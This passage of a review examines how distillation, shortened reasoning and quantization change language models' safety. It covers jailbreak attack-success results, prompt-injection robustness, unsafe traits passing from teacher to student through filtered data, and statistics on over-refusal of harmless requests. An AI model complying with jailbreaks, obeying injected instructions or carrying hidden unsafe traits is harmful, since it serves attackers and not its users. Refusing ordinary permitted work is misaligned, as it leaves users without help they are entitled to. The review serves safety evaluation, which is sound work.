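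Distillation with the template made every student less safe on both tests. Distillation without it reduced safety much less, although Llama's rate on HarmBench still rose by 18 points.

Much of this damage also occurred in the control, which was fine-tuned without a teacher. With the template, plain fine-tuning hurt Qwen slightly more than distillation did on both tests, and the same was true of Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Distillation was clearly worse than plain fine-tuning only on HarmBench, by 17 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma. Budathoki and colleagues also ran AdvBench and another test, but several of the control figures for those tests look like fractions printed as percentages, so they are hard to compare.

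To find out whether the teacher's or the student's template mattered, they gave it to only one of the two models. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student saw the template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. They conclude that the student's template is the main driver, but the results support this poorly, since the template did little damage when only the student saw it. The 18.3% is also hard to reconcile with the control, in which the student saw the template, had no teacher, and reached 53.2%. If both figures are right, a teacher that read the prompts without the template somehow kept the student's rate down.

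Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling without the template and deploying with it, but students trained that way learned less. Gemma's score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to only 23.6, compared with 30.2 when it trained with the template. The protection may also depend on the mismatch between training and use. When the researchers tested Qwen without the template, the version distilled without it gave harmful answers to 57.7% of SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 44.9% for the original and 54.1% for the version distilled with the template.

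Distilling with the template also changed the students' refusal direction more. Cosine similarity between this direction and the original fell to between 0.53 and 0.75 with the template, but stayed at 0.97 or higher without it. Rounding hardly changes the refusal direction, so distillation seems to alter more of the mechanism behind refusal than rounding does.

These students were all trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which reduces the computing resources needed for training by freezing the original weights W and training only two narrow matrices, B and A. The resulting model uses W + BA as its weights. Budathoki and colleagues expect similar damage when all the weights are trained, but they did not test this.

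### Distilling a safe teacher's refusals

If students lose their refusals because the training data has too few, an obvious remedy is to distil refusals as well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). They used LoRA to train three students on the teacher's answers to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 prompts from a different set, with GPT-4o as the judge model. The teacher gave harmful answers to 3.1% of the test prompts, a lower rate than any student's.

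All three students did worse after training. The researchers suspected that the teacher's more elaborate answers were the cause. A judge model classified 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which stay safe while engaging with a sensitive subject or an unsafe role-play. The researchers then trained the students again on only the simple refusals.

| Student | Attack success: before | All answers | Simple refusals | Arithmetic: before | All answers | Simple refusals |
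|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

With simple refusals in the training data, Llama and Qwen became safer than before distillation, while Gemma was still less safe. Accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell by 4 to 9 points whichever data the student models were trained on.

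Repeated training runs confirmed that the full data harmed Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's small rise could have been chance. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion weights, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA, its attack success rate still reached 19.8%. This test covered only one student, but it makes LoRA a less likely explanation for the damage Budathoki and colleagues found.

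Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose three causes that compound one another: boundary answers make safe and harmful harder to tell apart, students amplify the teacher's rare failures, and narrow training erases what a student knew. The follow-up supports the first cause, and the lost arithmetic fits the third. They offer little direct evidence for the second because they did not test removing only the teacher's unsafe answers from the data.

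In the follow-up, dropping the other answers also shrank the training set by about 40%, so some of the improvement may come from less training. The student may also have learned to refuse too often because it was trained only on refusals. The main results do not measure this, but the student's arithmetic scores show that it still answered most harmless problems.

### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

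Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, ranked 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion weights. They ran each model on five safety benchmarks under several kinds of attack, took its worst result on each benchmark, and averaged the five. The models distilled from R1 were among the three least safe families. The safest model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model with explicit safety training. In most families, larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones, so small size doesn't explain why the distilled models did badly.

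R1-distilled models consistently did worse in this ranking than the models they came from, but individual results vary. On AdvBench prompts with an added suffix, attack success against a 70-billion-weight Llama model rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation. On SORRY-Bench prompts with a similar suffix, Qwen3-8B produced harmful output 16.1% of the time and its R1-distilled counterpart only 9.0%. The ranking is based on worst results, so it can't show an improvement like that. Li and colleagues also count a response as harmful if either the reasoning trace or the answer is harmful, so a distilled reasoning model is judged on both, while a parent that answers directly is judged only on its answer.

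*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared R1-distilled models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights with ordinary chat models of the same sizes. In its headline result, the safety score (100% minus the attack success rate) fell from 80% to 20%.

The distilled models improved on some other measures and worsened on others. When the prompt contained examples of someone protecting private details, the distilled models leaked such details 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the chat models. Toxicity rose slightly on average, from 17.7% to 20.3%, but it halved in the 7-billion-weight Qwen and more than doubled in the 8-billion-weight Llama. Stereotyping increased. The distilled models also declined to judge 32% of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5%, so they had not become more willing to answer every kind of question.

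The drop from 80% to 20% probably overstates the effect of distillation. Kini and colleagues compared two of the students with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but Yamaguchi and colleagues report that those students were trained from the base Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen2.5 mathematics model. Those starting models never had the Instruct models' safety training, so distillation could not have removed it. The gap in safety still matters to someone choosing between a student and the corresponding Instruct model.

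### Safe answers with risky reasoning

Developers can add safety examples after distillation, but the choice of examples matters a great deal. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned three R1-distilled models and Qwen3-14B on 1,000 of R1's responses to jailbreak prompts. A safety filter had approved each response and its reasoning trace. The training data also included 100 harmless requests to limit over-refusal.

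This helped less than the researchers expected. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen student, average attack success fell from 63% to 38%. The researchers found five risky patterns in R1's traces. Sometimes R1 did not recognize that a request was harmful. In other traces it recognized the harm but considered helping anyway, or revealed dangerous details while reasoning about the request. It also sometimes rejected the core request but was undecided about the framing, such as whether to adopt the persona that the jailbreak asked for. Zhang, Loye and colleagues call this weak vacillation. In the fifth pattern, the trace concluded that R1 should refuse, but the answer complied.

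The filter removed most of these patterns, but the share of responses with weak vacillation doubled from 33% to 66%, because those responses contained nothing harmful in itself. Removing every pattern except weak vacillation brought no improvement, but removing weak vacillation as well cut attack success from 45% to 21% in a comparison with 250 training examples per version.

Only 6.6% of R1's responses were free of all five patterns, so filtering would have discarded nearly all of them. The researchers instead prompted R1 to assess the risk first and, if the request was harmful, to refuse at once without considering alternatives. They trained the student models on the new responses. The table gives attack success averaged over plain questions and two kinds of attack, and reasoning scores averaged over three tests.

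| Model | Attack success: before | R1's usual safe responses | R1's improved responses | Over-refusal: before | Improved | Reasoning: before | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 63.3% | 38.0% | 6.7% | 0.8% | 6.7% | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 60.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 47.2 | 41.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 52.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 7.3% | 73.5 | 73.4 |
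| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 58.0% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 10.7% | 80.0 | 76.6 |

The safety test had only 50 questions, so a difference of a few points means little, but the drops in score here are far larger. They also agree with what Zhang, Liu and colleagues found using a different teacher and different students. In both cases, safe responses that stayed close to the harmful request made poor training data, and clear refusals worked better.

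Training a reasoning model on clear refusals did not always make it safer. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues used a stock refusal with an empty reasoning trace, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student remained as unsafe as before. Qwen3-14B became very safe, but its score on a programming test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

### How much of the harm comes from distillation itself

Much of the evidence suggests that distilled models' weak safety comes from a lack of safety examples in their training data. The R1 students learned from about 800,000 samples, and 1,000 well-chosen safety examples were enough to bring their average attack success rate below 7%. R1 wrote the safety examples, so distillation also made the students safer. Dhoka and colleagues' work on pruned models fits this explanation, since retraining restored their Qwen model's caution only when the data included safety examples.

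Distillation also seems to have carried refusals over to Qwen3-8B. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, it learned from a 235-billion-weight teacher, without the reinforcement learning that the teacher had gone through. Yet of the four reasoning models they studied, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more than the two R1 students. Such refusals may fail under attack, however. Qwen3-14B, a larger model in the same series, gave harmful answers to 4% of Zhang, Loye and colleagues' plain questions, but to 84% and 92% of the same questions under two attacks.

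Safety examples could also fix a model that had lost its refusals through imitation, so the success of the 1,000 examples doesn't prove what caused the damage. It mainly shows that the harm could be avoided with little data. The control used by Budathoki and colleagues is better evidence on the cause. In four of their six comparisons with the chat template, distillation did at most about 2 points more damage than ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmless data.

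In the other two comparisons, the teacher did add to the damage, and by a lot in Llama's case. *To Distill or Not to Distill*, a 2025 conference submission that Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite, also found that distilling on probabilities weakened safety about 50% more than distilling on answers alone. Imitation can therefore do some harm itself, though missing safety data and ordinary forgetting seem to cause more. A cleaner test would train the same student under all four combinations of teacher or no teacher and refusals or no refusals in the data. Each of these studies covers only part of that design.

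### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Students can pick up specific habits from a teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues wrote the first sentence of the reasoning trace for two students of R1 and let them continue. Both students complied almost every time when the trace began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but nearly always refused when it began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". The researchers suggest that the students inherited this behavior from R1, although two models trained separately might also react the same way to such a cue.

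A student model can also inherit a trait from its teacher through training data that shows no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure. Researchers give a teacher a trait, for example by telling it to love cats, and collect its responses to unrelated prompts. They fine-tune a student on those responses and then ask it about the trait. The responses can be just continuations of number sequences, and *Mechanist* (2026) explains that researchers also remove any example with a possible link to the trait. The student may still become more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can drift towards related traits too.

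Unsafe behaviour can also pass from teacher to student this way. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained student agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on filtered data from unsafe teachers. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 points in one setting. In another, where the agents' tool calls were actually executed, it was 20.0 points higher than in a control group. Results differed widely between training runs. The student scored 65.7% on a general knowledge test, compared with 68.4% for the baseline, and did slightly better than the baseline at arithmetic, so ordinary benchmarks would have shown little sign of the problem. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) also found that a teacher with deliberately weakened safety can pass the weakness on through harmless data.

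It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which would make it less of a concern for developers who train all of a student's weights. Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's fine-tuning method.

The effect is also most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, which is unusual when the aim is to save money. A student with 8 billion weights can't start from the same weights as a teacher with 671 billion, and the R1 students started from Llama and Qwen models. Teacher and student do derive from the same model when a developer prunes a model and retrains what is left on the original's answers. If the original has an unsafe trait, removing suspicious examples from the retraining data may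 not keep the trait out of the smaller model, so the developer would need to test the smaller model's behaviour directly.

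## Shorter reasoning

Customers pay for the reasoning trace as well as the answer. At $10 per million tokens, a request that produces 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer costs 4.5 cents. If the trace shrinks to 1,000 tokens, the cost falls to 1.5 cents, which would save a company that handles a million such requests a day $30,000 daily. At 150 tokens per second, the user would wait 10 seconds instead of 30, and a model like Llama 3 70B would need about 1 GB less memory for the request's key-value cache.

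A model may use its reasoning trace to work out that a request is harmful, so shortening the trace could lead to fewer refusals. But some traces lead a model to help with a request it would otherwise have refused. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

### How developers and users shorten a trace

The cheapest method is to add "Be concise" to the model's instructions. This leaves the weights alone, but a model may not obey.

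*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) enforces the limit with a cut-off method called budget forcing. Software counts the tokens in the reasoning trace and, at the limit, inserts an end-of-trace marker and the words "Final Answer:", so the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. The same method can lengthen a trace by adding the word "Wait" when the model stops early, so that it continues reasoning.

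Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, object that a cut-off often interrupts the reasoning mid-step, which lowers accuracy. They train the model to plan for a given length instead, using reinforcement learning. They add an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training question, with a random target between 100 and 4,000, and calculate

reward = C − α × |target − tokens used|

Here C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003. If the target is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer that uses exactly that many scores 1, and a correct answer that uses 4,000 scores 1 − 0.0003 × 3,000 = 0.1. A wrong answer that uses exactly 1,000 tokens scores 0.

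This version, L1-Exact, also penalises traces that are too short. A variant called L1-Max treats the target as an upper limit:

reward = C × (0.5 + α × (target − tokens used)), kept between 0 and 1

A correct answer now receives a reward of 0.5 at 1,000 tokens and 0.68 at 400, so the model gets a higher reward for a shorter correct answer. On mathematics, L1-Exact scored about 1% below the same model trained without length targets.

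Neither formula contains a term for safety, and all 40,000 training questions are mathematics problems, so the reward would not change if the model stopped refusing harmful requests during this training. Developers have used the method in released models. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both reward formulas and with length targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey of such methods, notes that Kimi k1.5 also had a length penalty.

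Another approach, TokenSkip, leaves out the less informative tokens within a trace. "So now we need to add 12 and 30, which gives 42" might become "add 12 30 gives 42".

Most customers control reasoning only through an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, and the provider decides what each setting does. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that higher effort often raised overall success but failed some tasks that lower effort had solved. It warns that turning reasoning off may not save money for agents, perhaps because an agent that plans less takes more steps. Customers can't see how much reasoning they have bought or whether it helped, so a provider could shorten the reasoning behind a setting without their noticing.

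### What else changes when the trace gets shorter

Developers usually judge these methods by accuracy and tokens saved. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested safety, the handling of unanswerable questions, and accuracy in 29 languages. It compared each shorter-reasoning model with the model it came from, using the same prompts, temperature 0 and the same judge model for both.

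The safety tests used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and 176 harmful multi-step agent tasks from AgentHarm. The unanswerable questions came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and the model had to recognise this. Qwen3-8B was tested with the widest range of methods. All figures except the token counts are percentages, and lower scores are better only in the agent column.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses, HarmBench | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognised | Multilingual accuracy | Tokens per HarmBench prompt |
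|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 55.5 | 75.8 | 65.9 | 682 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 68.2 | 553 |
| L1-Max | 58.0 | 61.3 | 76.2 | 67.2 | 505 |
| "Be concise" | 63.0 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 | 880 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 54.3 | 75.0 | 60.3 | 500 |
| Preference training | 65.0 | 55.4 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 648 |

L1-Exact gave 40 fewer safe responses out of 400 than the original model and completed more of the harmful agent tasks. It also did better on unanswerable questions and in other languages, so a developer who ran only those two tests would have seen an improvement. TokenSkip mainly harmed multilingual accuracy. The instruction "Be concise" made the model less safe on HarmBench but slightly safer as an agent.

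The judge agreed with human labels on 90% of 513 responses. Each model answered each prompt only once, and Kaya's experiments with quantized models showed that trivial numerical changes can flip a tenth of such labels. TokenSkip and preference training lost 14 and 15 safe responses, which could be partly chance, but a loss of 40 is much harder to explain by chance.

The damage also depended on the model. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, L1-Exact barely changed safety, which had little room to fall because only 21.5% of the model's original responses were safe. But the share of unanswerable questions it recognised fell from 51.0% to 34.6%. When a method called O1-Pruner shortened QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning, safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2% while both other scores rose, the same pattern as in Qwen3-8B.

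#### The efficiency score

To compare methods across models, Zeng and colleagues combine the change in a score with the change in length:

efficiency = (new score ÷ original score)² × √(original tokens ÷ new tokens)

A result above 1 counts as a net benefit. For L1-Exact on HarmBench, this gives

(58.8 ÷ 68.8)² × √(682 ÷ 553) = 0.73 × 1.11 = 0.81

The same model scores 1.39 on multilingual accuracy. Each test is reported separately so that a gain on one can't hide a loss on another.

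The formula can still obscure a loss of safety within a single test. O1-Pruner lost the same 10 points of safety as L1-Exact, but it halved the number of tokens, from 1,718 to 847, so its efficiency on HarmBench is 1.02. By this measure, the shortened model is a slight improvement, although it responds unsafely to one more harmful request in every ten than the original did. Halving the tokens offsets this 16% relative fall in safety only because of the exponents chosen. Zeng and colleagues checked that the ranking of methods on Qwen3-8B holds under other exponents, but a ranking doesn't establish how much safety a saved token is worth. The change in safety is more useful to a buyer than the efficiency score.

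#### Shortening with less harm

The last row of the table shows their own attempt to avoid the damage. They took pairs of responses from two public preference datasets and kept the pairs in which the better response was also the shorter one. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

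On two sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's traces became 19.3% shorter with no loss of accuracy. Its safety fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10 points for L1-Exact. The same training made two other models safer, including a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from R1, whose safe responses rose from 71.5% to 82.2%.

This shows that a developer can shorten reasoning without a large loss of safety. The reason is less clear, because Zeng and colleagues did not separate the effect of the preference data from that of DPO. Their version also used only 26% fewer tokens than the original on the multilingual test, while L1-Exact used 41% fewer, and a smaller change might do less harm whatever the method. On harder competition problems, the traces from Zeng and colleagues' version grew by 5% to 7%.

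#### Whether shortness is to blame

Zeng and colleagues suggest two causes for the losses. Training for shorter reasoning may overwrite the weights that refusals depend on, similar to the forgetting seen in distilled students. A shorter trace may also leave the model less room to consider whether a request is harmful.

Their results fit the second explanation poorly. Telling Qwen3-8B to "be concise" made it less safe, but its outputs on HarmBench got longer. Harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, which might account for some of the increase. They also tested merged models, which combine the weights of a reasoning model with those of another model. One merged model used 84% fewer tokens on HarmBench than the original and gave safe responses slightly more often (75.2% against 71.5%). Other merges of the same model gave safe responses between 62% and 65% of the time.

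L1 models accept a target length, so asking the shortened Qwen3-8B for a long trace could separate the two causes. The missing reasoning would be the cause if the model's refusals came back, and otherwise it would be the training.

### More reasoning, more refusals

The best evidence that reasoning protects a model comes from requests whose harmful purpose is not obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. When a text stated the harmful request outright, the models avoided fulfilling it at least 95% of the time on average. They did much worse when they had to infer the purpose by combining information from different parts of the text.

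The researchers then varied the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B on these harder cases. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. The increase from medium to high effort brought the smaller gain and more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

The 27.0% that Fu and colleagues give across three text lengths looks wrong, because they also report 72% for the shortest and 12% for the longest. Even if no response at the middle length had been safe, the average would be 28%. Safety still clearly rose, from 72% to 92% with no surrounding text and from 12% to 63% with 64,000 tokens of it.

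The traces of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, suggest how this happens. At low effort, in 72.7% of cases the model pieced the information together without recognising that the result was harmful. This share fell to 13.0% at high effort. The share of cases in which it warned and then complied fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%.

### Less reasoning, more refusals

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found the opposite in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model both with and without reasoning. The table shows, in percent, attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts and accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition.

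| R1-distilled model | StrongReject, on | StrongReject, off | WildJailbreak, on | WildJailbreak, off | AIME, on | AIME, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 70.9 | 3.1 | 79.6 | 24.8 | 50.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 8B | 32.3 | 3.6 | 71.1 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 53.7 | 0.5 | 66.8 | 14.5 | 56.7 | 21.1 |

On StrongReject, attack success fell fairly steadily as the reasoning limit dropped from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the harmful request, attack success stayed high down to 32 tokens and dropped sharply only when almost no reasoning remained. The paper describes longer reasoning as safer in one sentence, but its data show the reverse. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites other work in which forcing shorter reasoning traces made answers less harmful.

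The fall in mathematics scores is a reason for caution, because a model that reasons badly may also fail at the harmful task. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in reasoning models compressed in other ways. Shrinking the key-value cache of the R1-distilled Llama 8B cut its harmfulness rating from 2.92 to 0.78 on a six-point scale, but also cut its AIME score from 47% to 20%. Across the paper's models, this kind of compression made refusals rarer, and the models tried to comply but produced useless answers.

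That probably doesn't fully explain Chen and colleagues' result, because they found a way to keep both the refusals and most of the reasoning ability. They recorded which requests a model refused with its reasoning off, trained a small classifier on those decisions, and used it to train the same model to decide whether to refuse before starting its reasoning trace. With reasoning on, attack success against the 7-billion-weight Qwen on StrongReject fell from 70.9% to 3.4%, while its AIME score fell only from 50.0% to 46.0%. The model evidently had a usable signal about harm before it began to reason, and the trace was overriding it.

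In the main version of the method, which used additional teachers, the same model also refused 11.4% of harmless requests, up from 4.0%. Those requests were ordinary instructions, so the refusal rate could be higher on harmless requests that look harmful.

### More reasoning, little change

Wu and colleagues varied the reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens in 12 open models. Refusal of plainly harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget. But longer reasoning helped against prompt injection, in which text that the model is processing contains instructions it should ignore. QwQ-32B ignored such instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and 75% with 16,000. It also got better at keeping a secret it was told to protect.

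In the injection test, the prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in the text it was given. Wu and colleagues argue that longer reasoning helps a model notice and apply a rule like that. A harmful request usually comes with no such rule, so the model has to judge the request itself.

Their result conflicts less with that of Chen and colleagues than it first appears to. Their smallest budget was 100 tokens and they never switched reasoning off, while the largest change on WildJailbreak occurred below 32 tokens. The two results still differ on StrongReject, where attack success was already falling between 1,024 and 100 tokens.

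Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, offer a reason why length might matter so little. They recorded the activations of four open models at the first token of the reasoning trace and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The classifier was right 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information came from how the model had processed the prompt.

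They then stopped traces at various points and sampled eight answers from each. Disagreement among the answers was

4 × q × (1 − q)

where q is the share that refuse. It is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if they split evenly. A single dissenting answer gives 0.44. After the first fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in every model, so most traces must have led to eight identical decisions. In a 4,000-token trace, the first fifth is 800 tokens. For these models, a cut-off at 1,000 would rarely change whether the answer is a refusal.

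Some traces appear to switch between reasons to refuse and reasons to comply. Ri and colleagues found such switches in 15% to 34% of traces, but 71% to 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the final decision.

Turning on reasoning left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the decision changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three models complied more with both, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

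More effort has no consistent effect on physical safety either. *RT-Safe* (2026) had recent models act in a simulated environment in real time and counted collisions. From low to medium effort, collisions fell from 36.8 to 28.2 for Sol, an OpenAI model, but rose from 20.0 to 29.8 for Astra and from 18.6 to 33.0 for Gemini. Astra and Gemini also completed more tasks at medium effort, which may have given them more opportunities to hit something.

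### What could reconcile these results

Longer reasoning helped most when a model had to piece together the harmful purpose from scattered information, and it helped little with plainly harmful requests. This makes sense if reasoning improves recognition, because the model already recognises plainly harmful requests. By the same logic, shortening reasoning is less risky for a chatbot that answers short questions than for an agent that reads long documents from strangers.

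The models differ too, which weakens that explanation. Fu and colleagues varied effort only in GPT-OSS models, which had explicit safety training. Chen and colleagues compared reasoning on and off only in R1-distilled models, for which Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training. The kind of request and the kind of model changed together, so these two experiments can't show which mattered. Ri and colleagues, however, gave all four of their models the same prompts. Reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B more cautious and the other three less cautious, which suggests that training matters.

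However, training on safety reasoning does not guarantee better judgement. Ri and colleagues also tested six kinds of safety training and found that most of them reduced one type of error but increased the other. For example, one lowered Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusal of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%.

Results also depend on whether the trace counts as output. When Wu and colleagues judged the trace instead of the answer, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. Robustness to plainly harmful requests, which had been flat, fell by 20 to 40 points. They explain this with a simple bound. If each token carries at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, then over L tokens

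chance of at least one harmful token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, the chance is at least 33% for a 4,000-token trace and 10% for a 1,000-token one. In a real trace, the risk varies from token to token. If the reasoning reaches a refusal at token 50, for example, later tokens may add little risk. But the bound shows why a shorter trace can be safer when users can read it, as they can with any open model.

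Hiding the trace removes only part of this risk. If a model can call software tools while it reasons, a harmful call takes effect whether or not anyone reads the trace. In a simulation of this setup, one model's robustness to injected instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

Training for length changes a model's weights, whereas a cut-off or an effort setting does not. The finding that a trace's first fifth usually settles the outcome applies to models with their original weights, so it may not hold for an L1 model, whose training may have altered that early decision. Models can also do some of their reasoning without writing it down. Recurrent-depth models do this by running the same layers several times, and *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of refusals when the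 layers are run fewer times.

### Safety training under a length limit

If L1's reward damages refusals because it ignores safety, the obvious fix is to add safety to the reward. Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*. They further trained L1 models with 1.5 and 8 billion weights on SafeChain, a set of safety examples with reasoning traces. The new reward combined a judge model's safety score with a length penalty like L1's, with length targets of up to 4,000 tokens.

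Both models became safer on 60 jailbreak prompts, and their safety rose with the length of the reasoning trace. This is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues saw in R1-distilled models, and it fits the idea that longer reasoning helps after a model has learned to reason about safety. The shortest traces, which save the most money, were therefore the least safe.

Balaji and colleagues then combined short traces with quantization. Rounding the weights to 8 bits lowered safety by 3 to 7 points, and rounding them to 4 bits lowered it far more. At 512 tokens, 4-bit rounding reduced the share of safe responses from 40% to 10%, or from 24 of the 60 prompts to 6.

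They propose using the speed gained from quantization to let models reason for longer. The 8-bit copy of the smaller model generated 107 tokens per second, compared with 72 for the original. With 2,048 tokens, it came within 1.4 points of the original's safety score with 1,024. But it took 19 seconds, while the original took 15, so in this example quantizing the model and letting it reason for longer saved no time and made it slightly less safe.

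## Confidence, truthfulness and stereotyping after compression

Refusal rates and attack success rates describe how a model responds to harmful requests. Most users ask ordinary questions, and a compressed model could fail them by being overconfident, getting facts wrong or repeating stereotypes. Several large studies have measured stereotyping in quantized models. There is less evidence on confidence, especially for distilled models, and the main recent tests of truthfulness only have a model choose between prewritten answers.

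### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a model gives ten answers and seven are correct.

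| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 8 | 90% | 6 | 75% | 15 points |
| Low confidence | 2 | 60% | 1 | 50% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14, so the model's confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average.

Compression can change a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. The model picks the option with the highest score, but its confidence depends on how far ahead that option is. If two options score 2.0 and 0, the usual conversion to probabilities gives the first one 88%. If rounding shrinks the gap to 1.0, the model still picks the first option, but with 73% confidence.

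This could make calibration better or worse. If confidence in the first group fell from 90% to 80%, the ECE would drop to 0.06, and if it rose to 98%, the ECE would be 0.20. Rounding that only lowers an overconfident model's confidence could therefore appear to improve the model.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. If a model gave 70% confidence to each of ten answers and seven were right, its ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which three to check. So researchers also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

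### Calibration in quantized models

In an early study from 2024, Proskurina and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ lowered models' confidence in correct answers and raised calibration error. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that these effects were disproportionately large on questions where the original model already had low confidence. Abbas and colleagues reported that the increases in calibration error reached about 0.04. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found only small changes in average confidence, which was usually slightly lower at 4 bits.

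Abbas and colleagues looked for the same effect in their eight small models, using five datasets at 8 and 4 bits. Of the 80 changes in ECE, 11 were large enough to distinguish from noise, and about four would be expected by chance. Calibration improved in six of the 11 and worsened in five.

The largest increase in ECE, 0.154, came mostly from a shift towards answering "no" rather than from poorer estimates of uncertainty. It occurred in SmolLM2 135M on a set of yes-or-no questions, where the model did little better than chance at telling the two answers apart. The correct answer was "yes" for 62% of the questions. The model answered "yes" 58% of the time at 16 bits, but only 19% of the time at 4 bits. When the researchers corrected for this shift, the 4-bit model's ECE was slightly lower than the 16-bit model's.

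Khan, L and Misri (2026) found a similar tendency in *Bits or permutations?* when they simulated plain 4-bit rounding in two small Qwen3 models. In the model with 0.6 billion weights, ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.33, but accuracy also fell by 14 points, which anyone testing quality would have noticed. In the 1.7-billion-weight model, ECE rose from 0.24 to 0.28 and accuracy fell by 6 points.

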